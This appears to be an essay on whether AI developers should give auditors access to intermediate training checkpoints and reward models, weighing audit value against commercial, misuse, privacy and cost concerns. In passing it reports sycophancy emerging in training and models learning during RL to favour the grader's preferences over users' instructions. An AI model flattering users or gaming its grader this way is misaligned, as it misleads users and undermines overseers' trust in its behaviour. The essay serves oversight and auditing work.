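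The dispute over sycophancy in Olmo 3 shows the benefit of disclosing checkpoints. Because the teams tested the same public checkpoints, a reader can see that they measured different behaviours, and can run one team's test on another team's models. If a closed developer reported that SFT had caused a behaviour in its own model, readers would have to accept or reject the claim without testing it.

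A developer could answer that researchers don't need the newest commercial model, because they can test general ideas on Olmo 3. This works for an idea such as "preference data from a strong and a weak writer transfers the strong writer's habits", but not for a claim about one particular model, such as that the RL stage of a commercial assistant made it more deceptive.

### Ending the reliance on substitutes

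With the true reference model, auditors would avoid the errors that come with using a substitute. Some developers have acted on this argument. The InternLM2 team, for example, released its models from before and after RLHF.

An auditor with a contract can get reward margins without the reference model's weights, because the developer can return that model's log-probabilities. But few auditors have contracts. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators with a lot of access and a large body of outside auditors who are more independent but see less. Unless developers publish the checkpoints, the outside auditors have to rely on substitutes.

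### Would a checkpoint reveal the recipe?

Developers object to disclosure on commercial grounds. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead offers evaluators deep access.

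The methods that help an auditor learn about training from a checkpoint would also help a competitor. For example, Beigi and colleagues used the rewards they recovered to train new models that were almost as good as the originals. A developer who publishes the model from the start of an RL stage alongside the final one may therefore come close to publishing the reward model too, although nobody has shown that recovering rewards this way works on a leading commercial model.

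Training data seems harder to recover, since the passages that Morris and colleagues selected using weight changes hardly resembled the real documents. A competitor with two checkpoints would probably learn something about what the training favoured, but much less about how the developer made the data or which experiments had failed. A long series of checkpoints would reveal more. For example, the distance between successive checkpoints offers clues to the learning rate, and a sudden change in the direction of the weight updates might mark a new dataset.

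Some developers also worry that competitors will copy their models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Goyal and colleagues note that ordinary API access is already enough for this. A competitor who wants to copy a product would usually prefer the finished model to an earlier, weaker one, so publishing an SFT checkpoint adds little to what the API already provides, though anyone with the weights can collect every token's probabilities in unlimited quantities, and the developer can't detect or block this.

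Disclosing a base model is different because a competitor can use it as a starting point. Alibaba and Meta allowed this when they published the base models behind Nemotron-Cascade and Tülu 3. A company that sells access to a closed model would give away most of its pretraining investment by doing the same.

None of this is a strong reason to refuse auditors access, because they can work on the developer's machines and take away only results. Some risk remains because auditors will remember what they saw, but *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

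### Misuse, private text and cost

A model saved before safety training may be easier to misuse, which is a reason to be cautious about publishing one from a very capable lineage. This concern hardly applies to sharing it with auditors who work under supervision.

Privacy and copyright raise a longer-lasting problem. Models can memorize parts of their training text, and Goyal and colleagues list exposure of personal information among the reasons companies resist deeper access. They also cite work that extracted training data through an API, so selling access to the final model may already expose some of that text. But an earlier checkpoint might reproduce a passage that later training suppressed in the final model. Basdevant and colleagues add that there is no simple way to remove one piece of information from a trained model without retraining it. If someone later withdraws consent, the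 developer can stop serving a private checkpoint but can't recall a published one.

The cost of storage is a weaker objection. For a 70-billion-parameter model, eight checkpoints saved between training stages would take up 1.1 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A thousand checkpoints saved within the stages would take up 140 terabytes, or nearly 1,000 terabytes with the optimizer state. A company that can afford to train the model can afford to store either set, though a university group might be able to afford only the set of eight.

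Research groups have published checkpoints on this scale before. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 Pythia models in 2023, or 2,464 in total, and the first OLMo release had more than 500, according to Basdevant and colleagues. These models were small. A developer of large models might spend more on documenting the checkpoints and answering questions about them than on the disks to store them. An auditor who requests only eight files and a list of their parents spares the developer most of that work.

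### Could checkpoints mislead people?

A developer might reasonably withhold checkpoints to avoid a widely shared mistake. Someone who downloads them without the data or documentation can easily draw the wrong conclusion. They might assume that Instruct-SFT was trained directly from Olmo 3's base model, or attribute an effect to DPO when it came from the models that generated the preference data. A critic could also present a half-trained model's worst answers as the developer's product.

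Auditors can misinterpret checkpoints, but they are more likely to make mistakes with only the final model. Checkpoints let an auditor identify when a behavior changed, even if the auditor is wrong about why. Without the training data, the auditor should claim only the timing. Developers could prevent the simplest errors by briefly stating what each checkpoint was trained from and why, and they can publish this even if they withhold the weights.

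### The dispute over what reviewers may publish

Auditors who receive a checkpoint may not be free to publish what they learn from it. In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that findings could expose trade secrets and that evaluators could take secrets to competitors.

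The measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators and preventing an evaluator from working at two companies at once. Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The overlap is especially large for alignment training. For example, an audit finding that the scorer gave higher marks to answers that agreed with the user would also disclose a detail of the reward.

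Both companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that reviewers could disclose any large cuts. According to the two sources, both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some reviewers had progressed by 8 October. Reuters also saw one contract that let reviewers publish confidential details without the company's consent.

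METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much these terms matter. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

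OpenAI's agreements from November contain similar limits. Apollo Research can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Checkpoints are therefore also useful for confirming what employees say. If an engineer mentions that flattery increased during RL, an auditor could measure the increase by sampling the model from before and after RL, without relying on the conversation. OpenAI could still ask for redactions, though not merely because a finding was unfavourable.

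Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter limit, under which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can't publish results about internal-only models, although the unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The announcement doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints, but most of them never leave the company, so the same rule could prevent an auditor from publishing any comparison between training stages. An auditor who negotiates access to checkpoints should settle whether such comparisons can be published before starting work.

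Critics consider the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations in OpenAI's pilot seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

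*Frontier AI Auditing* accepts some secrecy in exchange for deeper access. It recommends that the public get a summarized or redacted report while the board, the executives and in some cases regulators get the full version. This compromise is sensible for protecting a training recipe, but less satisfactory for establishing whether a developer told the truth about its training, because the people who most need convincing don't see the full report.

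### What open releases have shown

Open releases have helped research. Huang and Cai's survey of sycophancy depended on public checkpoints, as did Blank and colleagues' reruns of Olmo 3's DPO stage, which found a cause that a developer could act on. It is harder to tell whether these releases have made any widely used model safer, since a company that changed its data after reading the paper might never mention it.

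There is less evidence on harm. Basdevant and colleagues describe a February 2024 review by Kapoor, Bommasani and others, which proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. The review found that evidence of this risk was lacking in many cases. But it considered open models in general, not intermediate checkpoints, and it is almost three years old, which makes its finding little reassurance about the models of 2026.

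The case for disclosing a checkpoint should be judged by its marginal risk, which depends on whether the final weights are already public. If they are, anyone can fine-tune them to remove some of their safety training or bring back some base-model behaviour, as with gpt-oss-20b. Publishing the real base model would make that easier, but the extra risk is smaller than it first appears. If the final weights are private, publishing any capable checkpoint would give outsiders a model they couldn't otherwise download, so the marginal risk would be that of a new open release.

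Small open models are therefore a better guide to the benefits of disclosure than to its harms. If a method can separate the effects of SFT and DPO in a 7-billion-parameter model, it has a fair chance of working on a larger one, and an auditor can test whether it does. But the fact that people have done little damage with Pythia is almost no evidence of what they could do with the base model of a leading commercial system. The developers who published everything also had the least to lose. The Allen Institute doesn't depend on selling access to Olmo 3, so its experience can't show how much a company would lose by publishing a checkpoint of its main product.

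### Four items to consider separately

A request for "the checkpoints" covers items whose disclosure has very different drawbacks and uses. A developer who refuses to publish one item may have no good reason to withhold another from an auditor.

| Item | Main use in an audit | Main cost of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Measuring the total effect of post-training | Competitors can build on it |
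| SFT checkpoint | Separating imitation from preference training and RL | With the final model, it can reveal the reward |
| Checkpoints within RL | Finding when a behaviour grew | A dense series reveals how the run progressed |
| Reward model | Testing directly what earned a high score | Competitors can train on it |

Basdevant and colleagues make a broad case for publishing base models, arguing that developers can adapt them to new languages and tasks and that researchers can study their internals. The benefit for an alignment audit is narrower, because auditors can't use the base model to separate the stages of post-training. The commercial and misuse objections are also strongest for the base model. If the final model is closed, the reasonable course is to give auditors access to the base model without publishing it. If the final weights are already public, the argument for withholding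 the base model is much weaker, and many developers release both.

Publishing the SFT checkpoint would let auditors separate the effects of SFT from those of later training, and would often also give them the next stage's reference model. If the base and final weights are public, this adds little misuse risk, since the checkpoint lies between two models that people already have. The main drawback is that competitors could recover part of the reward. A developer that has already published the final weights should usually accept that, or else give auditors the log-probabilities. For a closed model, the SFT checkpoint may already be a capable assistant, so publishing it would be a major release in itself.

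Checkpoints from the start and end of RL show how much a behaviour changed, while those in between show whether it grew steadily or suddenly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that joint work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as RL progresses. OpenAI has agreed to let METR sample relevant checkpoints from its largest RL run to date and read the responses the model produced in training.

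An auditor doesn't need to test every checkpoint. Suppose an RL run lasts 10,000 updates, with a checkpoint every 200, and a behaviour jumps from 5% to 40% at some unknown point. The auditor tests the checkpoint in the middle, keeps the half that contains the jump, and repeats. Six tests are enough to find which of the 50 intervals contains the jump. If the behaviour grows gradually or rises and falls, the auditor would need to test evenly spaced checkpoints instead, but perhaps ten would be enough to show how the behaviour changed.

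The developer has to keep every checkpoint, because nobody knows beforehand which ones the search will need. Even finding the right interval may not reveal the cause, as Nautiyal's experiment showed. So there is a good case for letting auditors test checkpoints from within RL and for keeping those checkpoints for a fixed period, but only a weak case for publishing the whole series from a commercial model. Research that needs a whole series is better done on small open models.

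The **reward model** is a separate network, so it wouldn't appear in a list of the models that the released model was trained from, but it is the most direct evidence of what training rewarded. An auditor who suspects that it gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate can submit the same recipe with and without chocolate and compare the scores. They don't have to know β, assume that training reached its optimum, or find the reference model.

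Basdevant and colleagues argue that publishing reward models would make it easier for other developers to build safer models. For the same reason, a commercial developer would see publishing them as giving away expensive preference data in a usable form. An interface that returns scores for the auditor's own examples would protect most of the data's value, especially if it limited the number of queries.

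The reward model can't show what the trained model learned from it. A reward model might score flattery slightly higher without changing the final model's behaviour, because another reward outweighed it. The auditor needs the checkpoints from the start and end of the stage to find out. Many training stages, including Olmo 3's DPO and RL, also have no reward model. There the auditor should ask for the preference pairs, the code for the checks, or the judge's instructions, which take up far less space than a checkpoint and may be more informative.
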